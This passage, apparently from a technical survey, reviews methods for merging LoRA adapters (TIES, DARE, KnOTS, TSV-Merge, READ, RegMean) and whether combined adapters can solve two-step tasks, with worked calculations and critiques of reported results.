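A cosine near zero therefore doesn't rule out interference. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that cosine only weakly predicts the gain from merging, and that the strongest directions can overlap heavily even when the overall cosine is small.

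Interference gets worse when adapters differ in scale. If the second adapter is five times as strong, it adds 1.5b₂ to an input meant for the first, which is larger than the first adapter's own output. Interference also grows with the number of adapters. If there are twelve equally strong adapters with perpendicular write directions, and the relevant one has an overlap of 0.3 with each of the others, the eleven irrelevant outputs have a combined length of 0.3 × √11, or about 1, which is as large as the relevant output.

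Unrelated directions usually overlap much less than this. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the overlap is about 1/64. But a real input contains more than a₁. If all prompts that use a chat template share some component, and a₂ overlaps with it, the second adapter will respond even when a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular. This may be one reason Zhu and colleagues found that interactions between modules depended so heavily on the template.

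*Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (2025) extends the idea to whole updates. For each task, it defines an interference vector as the merged update minus that task's own part. In a linear layer, the error on an input is this vector multiplied by the input, so its size can't be calculated from the weights alone.

Modules can also interfere across layers, as in the earlier example of two perpendicular changes to weights that the network multiplies together. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) gives a more drastic case, in which the sum of two perpendicular changes outputs zero for every input. No merging method could have preserved both modules' behavior in that case, because they classify every non-zero input in opposite ways.

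In a deep network, a merged layer may produce activations whose average or spread differs from what later layers received in training. Song and Zheng describe earlier work which found that these mismatches explain many apparent failures to merge networks, and that rescaling the activations can correct the mismatches.

### TIES: trim, elect signs, merge

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, looked for interference in individual weights and identified two causes. One is dilution. If a large change to a weight matters to one module and the other modules barely change that weight, averaging shrinks the important change. The other is a sign conflict, in which one module raises a weight and another lowers it. Their method works as follows:

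1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest changes, typically the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes. The sign of the total becomes the elected sign.
3. Average only the non-zero changes that have the elected sign.
4. Multiply the result by a scaling factor λ and add it to the base model.

The table applies the first three steps to three modules with four weights each, keeping the two largest changes per module.

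| Weight | Module A | Module B | Module C | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.03 | 0 |

TIES restores the first weight to the full value that module A needs. The modules genuinely conflict on the second weight, and TIES follows the majority. Module A's training raised this weight by 0.6, but the merged model lowers it by 0.6, which is worse for module A than the plain average.

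Yadav and colleagues tested both causes on eleven (IA)³ adapters, which multiply a model's activations by learned numbers. Keeping only the largest 20% of changes left average performance about the same. Flipping the signs of the largest changes steadily reduced performance, while flipping the smallest 70–80% made little difference. Most of what these adapters learned is therefore in the large changes and their signs.

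TIES merging raised the average score from 63.9 to 66.4 for these adapters, from 73.3 to 76.9 for fully fine-tuned T5-large models, and from 70.1 to 73.6 for ViT-B/32. For T5-base, the gain was only 0.7 points. With fixed rather than tuned settings, TIES scored 69.7 on T5-base, below the 73.2 from plain addition.

Much of the method's gain came from getting the size of the merged change right, and less came from the sign vote than the method's name suggests. On validation data for the (IA)³ adapters, the full method scored 70.7. The score fell to 70.6 without trimming, 69.6 without the sign vote, 67.5 when trimmed values were counted as zeros in the average, and 65.5 when λ was fixed at 1.

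Better signs could still improve merging a lot. When signs from one adapter trained on all eleven tasks together replaced the vote, the merged score rose to 72.0, slightly above the 71.4 from separate adapters and close to the 73.1 from joint training. But anyone who has the jointly trained adapter no longer needs to merge. Sign conflicts also appeared between models trained on the same task, so opposite signs don't necessarily mean that two skills conflict.

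### DARE: drop and rescale

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, proposed a simpler way to thin out task vectors. DARE sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the surviving changes by 1 − p. A change Δw survives with probability 1 − p, so its average value is

(1 − p) × Δw/(1 − p) = Δw

The average output of each linear layer also stays the same. Individual outputs vary around this average, but the errors largely cancel when many small changes contribute. If 4,096 equal changes add up to one output, the typical error is about 5% of that output at p = 0.9 and about 16% at p = 0.99.

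Ordinary fine-tuning usually changed each weight by less than 0.002, and DARE could remove 90% or even 99% of these changes with little loss in performance if it rescaled the rest. Larger models tolerated the removal of more changes. Without rescaling, removing only 30–40% noticeably reduced performance. DARE failed on models with extensive further pretraining, whose weights had changed by around 0.03.

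*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that random dropping is sufficient for this but not necessary, because the edits only need to be random relative to the changes' effect on the loss.

The same calculation suggests that sparser modules don't interfere less on average, although Yu and colleagues hoped they would. If DARE preserves a module's average output on every input, it also preserves the average unwanted output on other modules' inputs. Fewer weights are changed by more than one module, but each remaining change is larger, so in the two-adapter example the second adapter still adds 0.3b₂ on average.

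Results on LoRAs support this. Li and colleagues merged sets of adapters on two language models, and both DARE and plain addition averaged 0.458 across their tests. Yu and colleagues do report gains, such as 3.2% on grade-school maths from merging an instruction-following model with a maths model. But that gain is relative to the maths model alone, so it doesn't show how much DARE added to ordinary merging.

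### KnOTS: merge in shared coordinates

Whether two modules have a sign conflict depends on the coordinates used. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) conflict in their second entry. Rotating both by 45 degrees turns them into (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), which don't conflict. TIES uses the model's original coordinates, which may be a poor choice for LoRAs.

KnOTS, the method in *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots*, first finds coordinates that the adapters share. For each weight matrix, it does the following:

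1. Place the updates side by side and take the SVD of the resulting wide matrix: [ΔW₁, ΔW₂, …] = UΣ[V₁ᵀ, V₂ᵀ, …].
2. Keep U and Σ as shared output directions and strengths. Each Vᵢ then describes one module in these shared terms.
3. Merge the Vᵢ matrices with an existing method such as TIES.
4. Multiply the result by UΣ to get the merged update.

If step 3 is plain addition, KnOTS changes nothing, because adding the Vᵢ matrices and multiplying by UΣ gives the sum of the original updates. Any benefit comes from trimming and voting in different coordinates.

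When eight rank-16 image adapters for ViT-B/32 were merged, plain addition and TIES both kept an average of 63.7% of the separate adapters' accuracy, and KnOTS with TIES kept 68.0%. Nearly all of this gain came from the handwritten digit, house number and traffic sign datasets. On six sentence-reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B, adding KnOTS to TIES raised the share kept from 90.0% to 92.9%. Adding KnOTS to DARE made almost no difference.

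These tests let the model choose only among the labels of the task being tested, which hides some confusion between modules. When the image model had to choose among all 748 labels from the eight tasks, accuracy was 43.6% with TIES and 46.8% with TIES plus KnOTS.

*KnOTS* suggests that LoRAs merge badly because their low rank makes different adapters process inputs in unrelated ways. Low rank can't be the whole reason KnOTS helps, since it also improved TIES by 4% on full-rank adapters. *PGSB* (2026) points out that KnOTS gives the modules shared output directions but leaves each with its own input directions. In the two-adapter example, the overlap of 0.3 is between input directions. *Compress then Merge* (2026) adds that the merged module usually has a higher rank than the original adapters, so storing it as an ordinary LoRA of the same size requires a further, lossy step.

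### Task singular vectors

Another approach tries to remove the overlap itself. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, describe the steps of this method, TSV-Merge, for T modules:

1. Take the SVD of each module's update in each layer and keep the strongest 1/T of its parts.
2. Collect the remaining read directions from all modules in one matrix and the write directions in another.
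3. Replace each matrix with the nearest one whose columns are all perpendicular.
4. Recombine the new directions with the original strengths, scale the result and add it to the base model.

In the two-adapter example, step 3 turns each read direction by about 9 degrees. On the input a₁, the first adapter's response falls from 1 to 0.99. The second adapter's unwanted response falls only by half, from 0.3 to 0.15, because the input still points along the first adapter's old read direction.

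*Model Merging* (2026) reports that TSV-Merge reduced the measured overlap between modules and raised accuracy in merges of 8, 14 and 20 image tasks on ViT-B/32. The method's trimming and orthogonalization steps worked better together than their separate gains would suggest. *AdaRank* (2025) argues that interference persists in SVD-based merging because decomposing each task separately leaves the directions of different tasks correlated.

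### Merging public language models

Much of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers with clearly distinct tasks. Hitit and colleagues tested merging on the kind of models people share. They took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and found 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random subsets and tested the results on 16 general benchmarks. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points.

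| Method | 2 models merged | 6 merged | 12 merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Model Stock averages the fine-tuned models and moves the average back towards the base model, further when the models differ more. Subspace Boosting strengthens the weaker directions of a merged update, and Iso-C gives all the directions of the update equal strength.

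Only plain task arithmetic gave reliable gains, and most were below one point. Every merge of six or more models beat its base model, even though the individual fine-tuned models scored 1.1 points below their base on average and only a quarter of them beat it.

These gains don't show that merging preserved the models' separate skills. In this study, task arithmetic divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of models, so with twelve models each vector is added at a twelfth of its strength. If the twelve vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their average is 29% as long as any one of them. The merged model therefore stays close to the base. Without the division, accuracy fell quickly as λ increased.

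The benchmarks also mostly test general knowledge and reasoning. One of the merged Llama models evaluates business offers from the television programme *Shark Tank*, and none of the tests measure whether that skill remains after merging.

Differences in step size also make the methods harder to compare. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights several times as far as task arithmetic did. The team tuned λ to 0.1 for TIES but ran TSV-Merge and Iso-C at λ = 1. A smaller step might have avoided much of their loss, so the result is stronger evidence against using them with these settings than against separating directions.

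Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic usually beat the best individual fine-tuned model. For the two Qwen models, this comparison can't be right as reported, because most of the individual models beat the supposed best one. For Llama, the twelve-model merge beat the best individual model by 0.8 points at 3 billion weights but fell 0.6 points short at 8 billion.

Merging worked better when the models were chosen for their clear roles. The test used three medical and three mathematical models for each Qwen base. Merging all six with task arithmetic or TIES gave nearly the same scores in each subject as merging only the three models for that subject. This suggests little interference between the two subjects, although comparing merges doesn't show how much of each original model's skill was left.

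### Does it help to make modules perpendicular?

Several of these methods assume that modules interfere less when they are perpendicular. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, using adapters for SDXL, an image generator. They trained one LoRA for each of 30 concepts, such as a particular object, and combined every pair to draw both concepts in one picture. Each merging method produced four pictures per pair, or 1,740 pictures.

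To make the adapters' outputs exactly perpendicular, they assigned each output coordinate at random to one of the two adapters, set the other adapter's value there to zero and doubled the one they kept. Discarding half of each output could itself affect the pictures, so as a control they also dropped half of each adapter's outputs independently, which allowed the remaining halves to overlap.

Five people compared the pictures and chose the one that better showed both concepts. By majority vote, they preferred perpendicular outputs to the control in 52.7% of cases, close to an even split. They preferred ordinary addition to perpendicular outputs in 81.3% of cases, probably because it produced better-looking pictures. Making the outputs strictly perpendicular did not clearly improve how well the pictures showed both concepts.

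The two-adapter calculation helps to explain why. The masks make the write directions perpendicular but leave the read directions unchanged, so each adapter still responds to the same inputs. Later layers then mix the outputs back together. The experiment also differs from an ordinary library because both adapters are supposed to act on the same picture. It doesn't test whether perpendicular read directions would keep a French adapter from affecting a database query.

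Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025), in *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, drew a more favourable conclusion about orthogonality. They trained rank-4 adapters for GPT-2 Small on questions about mathematics, medicine and finance, and simply added them. They then compared the perplexity of each sum (lower is better) with that of one rank-4 adapter trained on the combined data.

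| Adapters | Perplexity, joint training | Perplexity, sum | Change | Typical cosine between adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and medicine | 482.9 | 438.9 | −9.1% | 0.051 |
| Maths and finance | 93.8 | 98.1 | +4.5% | 0.058 |
| Finance and medicine | 205.6 | 262.3 | +27.6% | 0.071 |
| All three | 127.8 | 191.3 | +49.7% | – |

Pairs with a higher cosine had worse results, and Cao and colleagues suggest that the relationship may be linear. But their line is fitted to only three pairs, and it predicts a −105.7% change in perplexity at a cosine of zero, which would make perplexity negative. The comparison with joint training also favours addition, because the sum of two rank-4 adapters can have rank 8, while the jointly trained adapter has only rank 4. Even so, the sum of all three adapters was clearly worse than joint training.

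Overlap seems to arise mainly in the feed-forward matrices. For mathematics and medicine, the cosines reached 0.13 there but stayed below 0.03 in the attention matrices. Cao and colleagues suspect that the shared question-and-answer format is partly responsible.

### READ: a trained link between frozen adapters

The small trained link that repaired Li and colleagues' six GLUE adapters comes from READ, a method they published in September 2026. READ adds skills one at a time. It keeps the adapters frozen and trains a small matrix that controls how much of each adapter's write directions the model adds in response to each read direction. Adding a sixth skill to their Llama model requires training only 21,504 numbers.

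The tests of READ used 32 sequences of added skills, covering two language models, four groups of tasks, two random seeds and two orders. Each test compared READ's final model with the best result from fourteen other ways to merge the same adapters. READ scored higher in 24 of the 32 sequences, and 0.073 higher on average. The table shows some of the results, with 1 as a perfect score. Scores can be negative because GLUE includes correlation measures.

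| Method | GLUE, Llama 3B | GLUE, Qwen 4B | BIG-Bench Hard, Llama 3B | BIG-Bench Hard, Qwen 4B | Average, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | −0.083 | 0.087 | 0.421 | 0.776 | 0.458 |
| TIES | 0.047 | 0.154 | 0.425 | 0.779 | 0.414 |
| KnOTS with TIES | 0.238 | 0.342 | 0.394 | 0.748 | 0.508 |
| RegMean | 0.631 | 0.775 | 0.439 | 0.768 | 0.684 |
| READ | 0.823 | 0.838 | 0.445 | 0.770 | 0.774 |

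RegMean, a method from 2022, beat the newer repairs by a wide margin. For each matrix, it chooses the merged weights whose outputs are closest to each module's own outputs on that module's inputs. This requires statistics about the inputs, which the other merging methods in the table don't use. Its success is consistent with the two-adapter calculation, where interference depends on the inputs as well as the weights. In the KnOTS image test, however, RegMean kept only 60.9% of the adapters' accuracy, less than plain addition.

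All eight of READ's losses came on BIG-Bench Hard, where the best alternative scored about 0.01 to 0.02 higher. Li and colleagues attribute these losses to a failure to learn the new skills well enough, not to damage to the old ones.

Each time READ adds a skill, it makes a full training pass over examples from all the old tasks as well as the new one, which also gives it a data advantage over merging methods that do no training. A single LoRA trained on all of that data would be a more demanding comparison.

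Li and colleagues say that READ preserves old skills "by construction", because a new adapter can read along the old adapters' read directions but can't write along their write directions. For two rank-1 adapters, with the second one new, the joint output is

(a₁·x)b₁ + (d a₂·x + g a₁·x)b₂

READ trains only d and g. The first term is frozen, and it is the same as it was before the new adapter arrived. But the model's output is the sum of both terms, and nothing switches off the second one on old inputs. With an overlap of 0.3 and x = a₁, the sum is

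b₁ + (0.3d + g)b₂

The old output stays the same only if g = −0.3d. Training can reach this value, and the link then exactly cancels the interference in the original example, but training is pushed toward it only because the data includes old tasks. The method also doesn't require b₂ to be perpendicular to b₁, so a new adapter can still weaken an old one's output. In later layers, even the frozen terms may change, because they receive different inputs.

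The construction therefore preserves the old adapters' weights but does not guarantee that their behaviour stays the same. In practice, average scores on the old skills barely changed as the team added more skills. The team counted an addition as successful if it closed at least half the gap between plain averaging and a retrained model on the new task, lowered old scores by at most two points on average, and lowered no single old score by more than five points. By this standard, 72 of 92 additions succeeded.

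The read-only rule may not be what made the difference. Li and colleagues also tried six versions of the method, varying the link directions and how the adapters' factors were written. The final scores were all within 0.017 of one another, with overlapping confidence intervals. Converting the factors to a standard form did make READ more consistent. Swapping each adapter's factors for an equivalent pair shifted the final scores by an average of 2.8 points without the standard form but only 0.7 points with it. Someone could test directly whether old skills are preserved by training the link on new-task data alone and measuring how much of those skills remains.

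## Can combined modules solve tasks that none of them was trained on?

Most tests of merging measure coexistence, meaning whether the merged model can still do each module's own task. Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, point out that merging for this purpose mainly saves storage, since a user could instead keep the modules separate and load the one for the task at hand. Composition, the stronger sense of composability, requires the combined model to perform a new task that draws on two or more modules at once.

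A merged model can retain the skills it was built from without combining them well. Tam and colleagues fine-tuned copies of mT5, a multilingual Google model, on five tasks, each in a different language. They merged the copies and tested the merged models on task-language pairs that no copy had been trained on. Across eight merging methods, those that best preserved performance on the original tasks tended to do worse on the new pairs. In image classification, however, performance on the original tasks and on new combinations rose together.

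### A question that needs two adapters

*When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* (Chen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) studies composition with questions that depend on two facts. One adapter is trained on who is married to whom, and another on who lives where. The combined adapters are then tested on where a person's spouse lives.

In *Position* (Chen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of this work, each dataset has 100 chains of a person, a spouse and a place. Every question has 50 wordings, two of which are kept for the final test. The relationships are all invented, so the base model can't already know them. In one dataset the names and places are invented too. In another they are real but falsely matched, so that Barack Obama is married to Madonna, who comes from Mumbai.

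The team mainly combined adapters by averaging them or with Arrow routing, neither of which needs training data.

### Why adding updates mixes the answers

Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of composition fails in a simple transformer with one layer and one attention head, which attends equally to all the earlier words. Its weights are random and frozen, except for a final matrix W that turns the layer's activations into a score for each possible answer. The layer is wide enough to store as many facts as needed, and each adapter changes a single fact.

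Suppose the prompt "Ann's spouse" produces activations v, and an adapter changes the answer from Carl to Bob. If training keeps the adapter's weights as small as possible, its update must be

ΔW = (e_Bob − e_Carl)vᵀ / ‖v‖²

where e_Bob is a vector with 1 in Bob's position and 0 everywhere else. The adapter reads along v, raises Bob's score and lowers Carl's. Like any rank-1 adapter, it also acts on other prompts in proportion to their overlap with v.

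Now add a second adapter, which moves Bob's home from Rome to Oslo. The prompt "home of Ann's spouse" overlaps with what both adapters read, so together they contribute

c₁(e_Bob − e_Carl) + c₂(e_Oslo − e_Rome)

with c₁ and c₂ both above zero. The correct change would involve only the cities. The theorem states that the sum is therefore wrong, although Oslo could still get the highest score if c₂ were large enough.

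An example with two couples makes the difficulty clearer. Each word in a prompt has its own coordinate, there is no nonlinear step, and the base model gives every answer a score of zero. Adapter 1 learns that Ann is married to Bob and Uma to Vic. Adapter 2 learns that Bob lives in Oslo and Vic in Lima. The table gives the scores after adding the smallest updates that fit these facts.

| Question | Words in the prompt | Bob | Vic | Oslo | Lima |
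|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's spouse | Ann, spouse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's home | Bob, home | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Home of Ann's spouse | Ann, spouse, home | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Home of Uma's spouse | Uma, spouse, home | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The modules don't interfere with each other, since both single-step questions get exactly the right scores. But the two-step question doesn't include Bob's name, so adapter 2 can respond only to the word "home" and raises the scores for Oslo and Lima equally. Making adapter 2 four times as strong would put the cities ahead of the names, but the two cities would still be tied, whether the question was about Ann or Uma.

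Suppose f looks up a person's spouse and g looks up a person's home. Finding the home of x's spouse requires g(f(x)), but adding the adapters gives something closer to f(x) + g(x). Chen and colleagues extend this argument to learned mixing weights, Arrow, and libraries that include adapters for other two-step questions.

### What happened in full-size models

The experiments used six language models with 3 to 70 billion weights. With only the spouse and home adapters, accuracy stayed below 10% on every model and dataset, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives results for four of the models on the dataset with real names. The last column is for a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

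| Adapters and method | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse and home, Arrow | 1.0 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| One adapter trained on both relations | 7.8 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Spouse, home and spouse's home, averaged | 10.8 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 56.9 |
| Spouse, home and spouse's home, Arrow | 73.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spouse and home, both with worked examples, Arrow | 73.5 | 85.3 | 94.1 | 90.3 |
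| Spouse and home, both with examples but no written steps, Arrow | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Accuracy rose sharply when the library included a third adapter, trained directly on where each person's spouse lives. But this adapter had already learned the test answers in other wordings, and it scored 100% on its own. Arrow was therefore retrieving an answer stored in one adapter, and averaging the adapters often lost that answer.

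It helped to also train both adapters on worked examples about invented people, none of whom appeared in the test. Each solution first named the person's spouse and then gave the spouse's home. This probably helped because the model learned to write down the spouse's name, which gave the home adapter the input it needed. Arrow can also switch adapters between the two steps. Averaging the same adapters instead of using Arrow gave only 2–15% accuracy.

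The examples didn't have to cover the same pair of relations. Accuracy was still 43–92% when one adapter's examples were about where a spouse studied and the other's were about where a child lived. But it was only 9–35% when just one adapter was given examples. Familiar names also mattered. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 65% when the test used invented people and the worked examples used celebrities.

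A larger library did not solve the problem. The team combined adapters for five single relations and five two-step questions, then tested the combination on a sixth two-step question built from relations in the library. The best score was 21%, and most were below 10%.

### Does the theorem cover models with many layers?

The proof does not extend to deeper models, where an early layer could identify Bob and a later layer could use that result to find Oslo. The model in the proof has no later layer. Real models failed on similar questions in the experiments, but the cause may be different.

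The failure also occurs without combining adapters. In the example with two couples, a single adapter trained on all four facts would produce exactly the same update as the sum of the two separate adapters. In the experiments, one adapter trained on both relations reached at most 11%.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found the same problem in models that had not been merged. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented marriages and birthplaces, along with two-step examples about other people. The models recalled the individual facts. Their accuracy on new two-step questions was high when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

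The model may have stored the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, where it could not use the result of the first lookup. To test this, Balesni and colleagues trained the marriages into layers 0–12 of a Llama model and the birthplaces into layers 12–24, but the model still failed when it had to answer immediately.

However, models could often combine a newly learned fact with one from pretraining. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language without writing out any intermediate steps. So real models can chain facts internally, which the theorem's one-layer model can't represent. This suggests an adapter may combine more easily with the base model's knowledge than with another adapter. Chen and colleagues' main test doesn't address this, because both of its facts are new to the model.

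### Mathematics, code and general knowledge

Chen and colleagues also tested whether adapters for easier problems could be combined to solve harder ones. They trained one adapter on ordinary maths word problems and another on versions with one extra condition, then tested the combination on 100 problems with two extra conditions.

For a general Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, averaging the adapters raised accuracy from 5% to 10%. For two Qwen models specialised in mathematics, it roughly halved accuracy, from 47% to 24% in one and from 68% to 34% in the other. Arrow did worse in all three cases. The adapters were trained on solutions in plain language, and adding them stopped the smaller maths model from writing code, which it had done for 12% of problems. The share of its answers with calculation errors rose from 29% to 56%.

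The team then trained new adapters on solutions that shared a reusable Python template. With a prompt that invited code, the best combination scored 20% for the smaller maths model, compared with 18% for the base model, and 40% for the larger one, still below the base model's 47%. The smaller model's gain is modest, and the template had an advantage because GPT-4o wrote it from solutions at all three difficulty levels, including the one tested.

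The 2026 version adds tests of code generation across languages and questions on history and geography. It concludes that reuse often fails when adapters hold logically separate knowledge, but can succeed when their training data shares reasoning patterns or reusable code. Chen and colleagues see this as closer to shallow pattern matching than to logical integration. Being able to write out two-step solutions to questions about unfamiliar people is still useful, but the adapters had to learn that method from examples.

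### When two skills shape the same answer

Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) report the best-known favourable result in *LoRA Soups*. They trained one adapter for Llama-7B on maths problems and another on code, then tested the model on GSM-Hard, a set of school maths problems with very large numbers. The model had to write a Python program for each problem, and running the program gave the answer.

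Their merging method, CAT, adds the two updates with a separate learned weight for each adapter in every layer. It learns these weights from a small sample of the two adapters' training data, so it needs no examples from GSM-Hard.

| Model | Accuracy on GSM-Hard |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.9% |
| Code adapter | 8.0% |
| Maths adapter | 14.2% |
| One adapter trained on both datasets | 18.8% |
| Both adapters merged with CAT | 21.1% |

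Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the merged model must solve problems that neither adapter can solve alone. The code adapter adds 2.1 points to the base model's score and the maths adapter adds 8.3, so together they should solve at most 16.3% of the problems. This assumes that each adapter still solves everything the base model could solve. Without that assumption, the two could solve up to 8.0 + 14.2 = 22.2%, which is more than the merged model's score. Comparing results problem by problem would show whether the merged model solves any that both adapters miss.

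*Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference* (2025) later tested the same pair of skills. The maths adapter scored 11.8%, plain task arithmetic 11.9% and the best merge 15.7%. The maths adapter produced invalid code for 562 problems, and the best merge for 201. If the test used all 1,319 problems in GSM-Hard, about 20% of the maths adapter's valid programs were correct, compared with 19% for the best merge. The gain therefore seems to come from writing more valid programs rather than from better mathematics.

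Solving maths problems with code does combine two skills, but unlike the spouse question, it doesn't require one adapter's answer before the other can contribute. The maths adapter can help the model decide what to calculate, while the code adapter helps it write the calculation in Python. Both can respond to the original prompt, so adding their effects can help. When Chen and colleagues tried CAT on the spouse questions, it scored only 21%, even after learning its weights from half of the two-step answers. Averaging, Arrow and TIES scored 3–4%.

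Prabhakar and colleagues found similar benefits when they combined subject knowledge with question answering. On biomedical texts, merging an adapter trained on biology textbooks with one trained on reading comprehension beat either adapter alone. For questions about a *Dungeons & Dragons* manual, CAT beat training on both datasets, but looking up passages in the manual worked better still. In their only test with three modules, they merged adapters for three prompt formats, and every merging method did worse than training on the combined data.

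*LatentSkill* (2026) reports a smaller success in a simulated household. A module for examining objects solved four more of 31 examining tasks when a module for picking up objects was added to it, and it failed none that it had solved alone. This version included the instructions common to both skills only once, whereas simply adding the complete modules would have counted them twice.

### Controlling sentiment and topic together

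Skills that act on the same answer can still combine badly. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, trained QLoRA modules to control a text's sentiment or topic. QLoRA trains a LoRA while storing the base model at reduced precision. Their preferred method sums the modules' outputs, which is equivalent to adding the weight updates at full strength.

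Combining closely related modules worked well. The sum of three sentiment modules, each trained on a different set of reviews, controlled sentiment about two percentage points better on average than the single module trained for each test set.

Combining sentiment with topic was much less successful. One module was trained on all the sentiment data and another on all the topic data. The table shows the percentage of texts that matched both requested attributes.

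| Modules | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| Sentiment only | 25.7 | 26.4 | 21.5 |
| Topic only | 22.6 | 24.0 | 26.1 |
| Both, outputs summed | 23.9 | 26.8 | 25.5 |

Using both modules barely improved on using the better one alone, and for two of the three base models it slightly reduced the score. Other ways of combining the modules gave similar results.

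Results for short essay openings suggest why. With both modules attached to Llama 3, 88% of texts had the right sentiment when the prompt requested only sentiment, and 62% had the right topic when it requested only a topic. If these successes were independent, about 55% of texts should meet a joint request, but only 36% did. The two scores use slightly different ways of combining classifier judgements, but the gap is large. The model kept most of each skill but often failed to use both in the same text. Lorandi and Belz didn't test reasoning.

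### Telling composition from other gains

Merged modules can score higher on a new task without having combined their skills. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) tested the reuse of 958 public LoRAs for Llama 3.1 8B on 62 tasks, with 100 labelled examples per task. Merging the LoRAs with learned weights improved on the base model, but did little better than training a new LoRA on the same examples.

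They then included the new LoRA in the merge. Replacing the public LoRAs with ones containing random numbers gave similar results, so much of the benefit probably came from a general effect of merging on training, such as less overfitting, rather than from the public LoRAs' skills. The team did find transfer when they built a library of adapters closely related to the test tasks. Random adapters are therefore a useful control when testing whether combining the skills in a library can solve a new task.

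Failed tests can mislead too, because merging may not be what caused the failure. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) describes an attempt to answer two-step questions about films by merging adapters for individual films or people. The correct answers often depended on facts that neither adapter contained, so even perfect merging could not have produced them.

Merging adapters can also make individual facts harder to retrieve. *Latent Merger* (2026) used a trained network to combine adapters that each held one document. On Qwen3-8B, the score for overlap with the correct answer was 5.0 with no adapter, 54.8 with the right document's adapter alone, 24.2 after merging 20 adapters and 21.5 after merging 50. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) compared four ways of merging five document adapters and concluded that the problem came from combining separately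 trained adapters, whichever method was used. To answer a two-step question from such a library, the model would have to retrieve both facts and connect them.

One way to avoid both problems is to run the adapters in sequence. *Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking for On-device Large Language Models* (2025) includes this as a baseline, feeding one adapter's output to the next. For the spouse question, the first adapter would return "Bob", and the system would then ask the second where Bob lives, so each adapter would answer only the kind of question it was trained on. This requires two runs of the model, and something outside the adapters has to split the question into the right steps.

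## Do the directions inside an adapter have readable meanings?

A rank-8 LoRA computes eight inner numbers at each adapted matrix. In an ordinary adapter, these numbers don't have fixed meanings such as "this is a chemistry question", because many pairs of factors B and A give the same update but different inner numbers. Researchers avoid this with rank-1 adapters or with a sparse nonlinear step between A and B. Either choice gives each inner number a definite identity, but only experiments can show whether a person can interpret it.

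### A rank-1 adapter for reasoning

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai trained a rank-1 LoRA on every attention and feed-forward matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The training data was 1,000 problems with worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. The adapter has less than 0.03% as many weights as the base model, yet it recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning.

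| Test | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mixed maths) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME scores match 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so the 73% depends on a handful of problems.

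The team labelled each of the adapter's 448 read directions as follows:

1. Record its activity over the whole training set.
2. Collect the 64 passages where it is most active.
3. Ask a language model, GPT-5-mini, to explain in at most ten words what the direction responds to.
4. Have the same model rate the direction as clean, broad but consistent, or mixed.

GPT-5-mini rated about 22% of the directions as clean. One responds to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables in maths, and a third to the numbers that mark positions in a molecule's name. It rated neurons, the units in the base model's feed-forward layers, as clean about as often. The adapter's directions responded more often than the neurons did to solutions, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that steer an argument.

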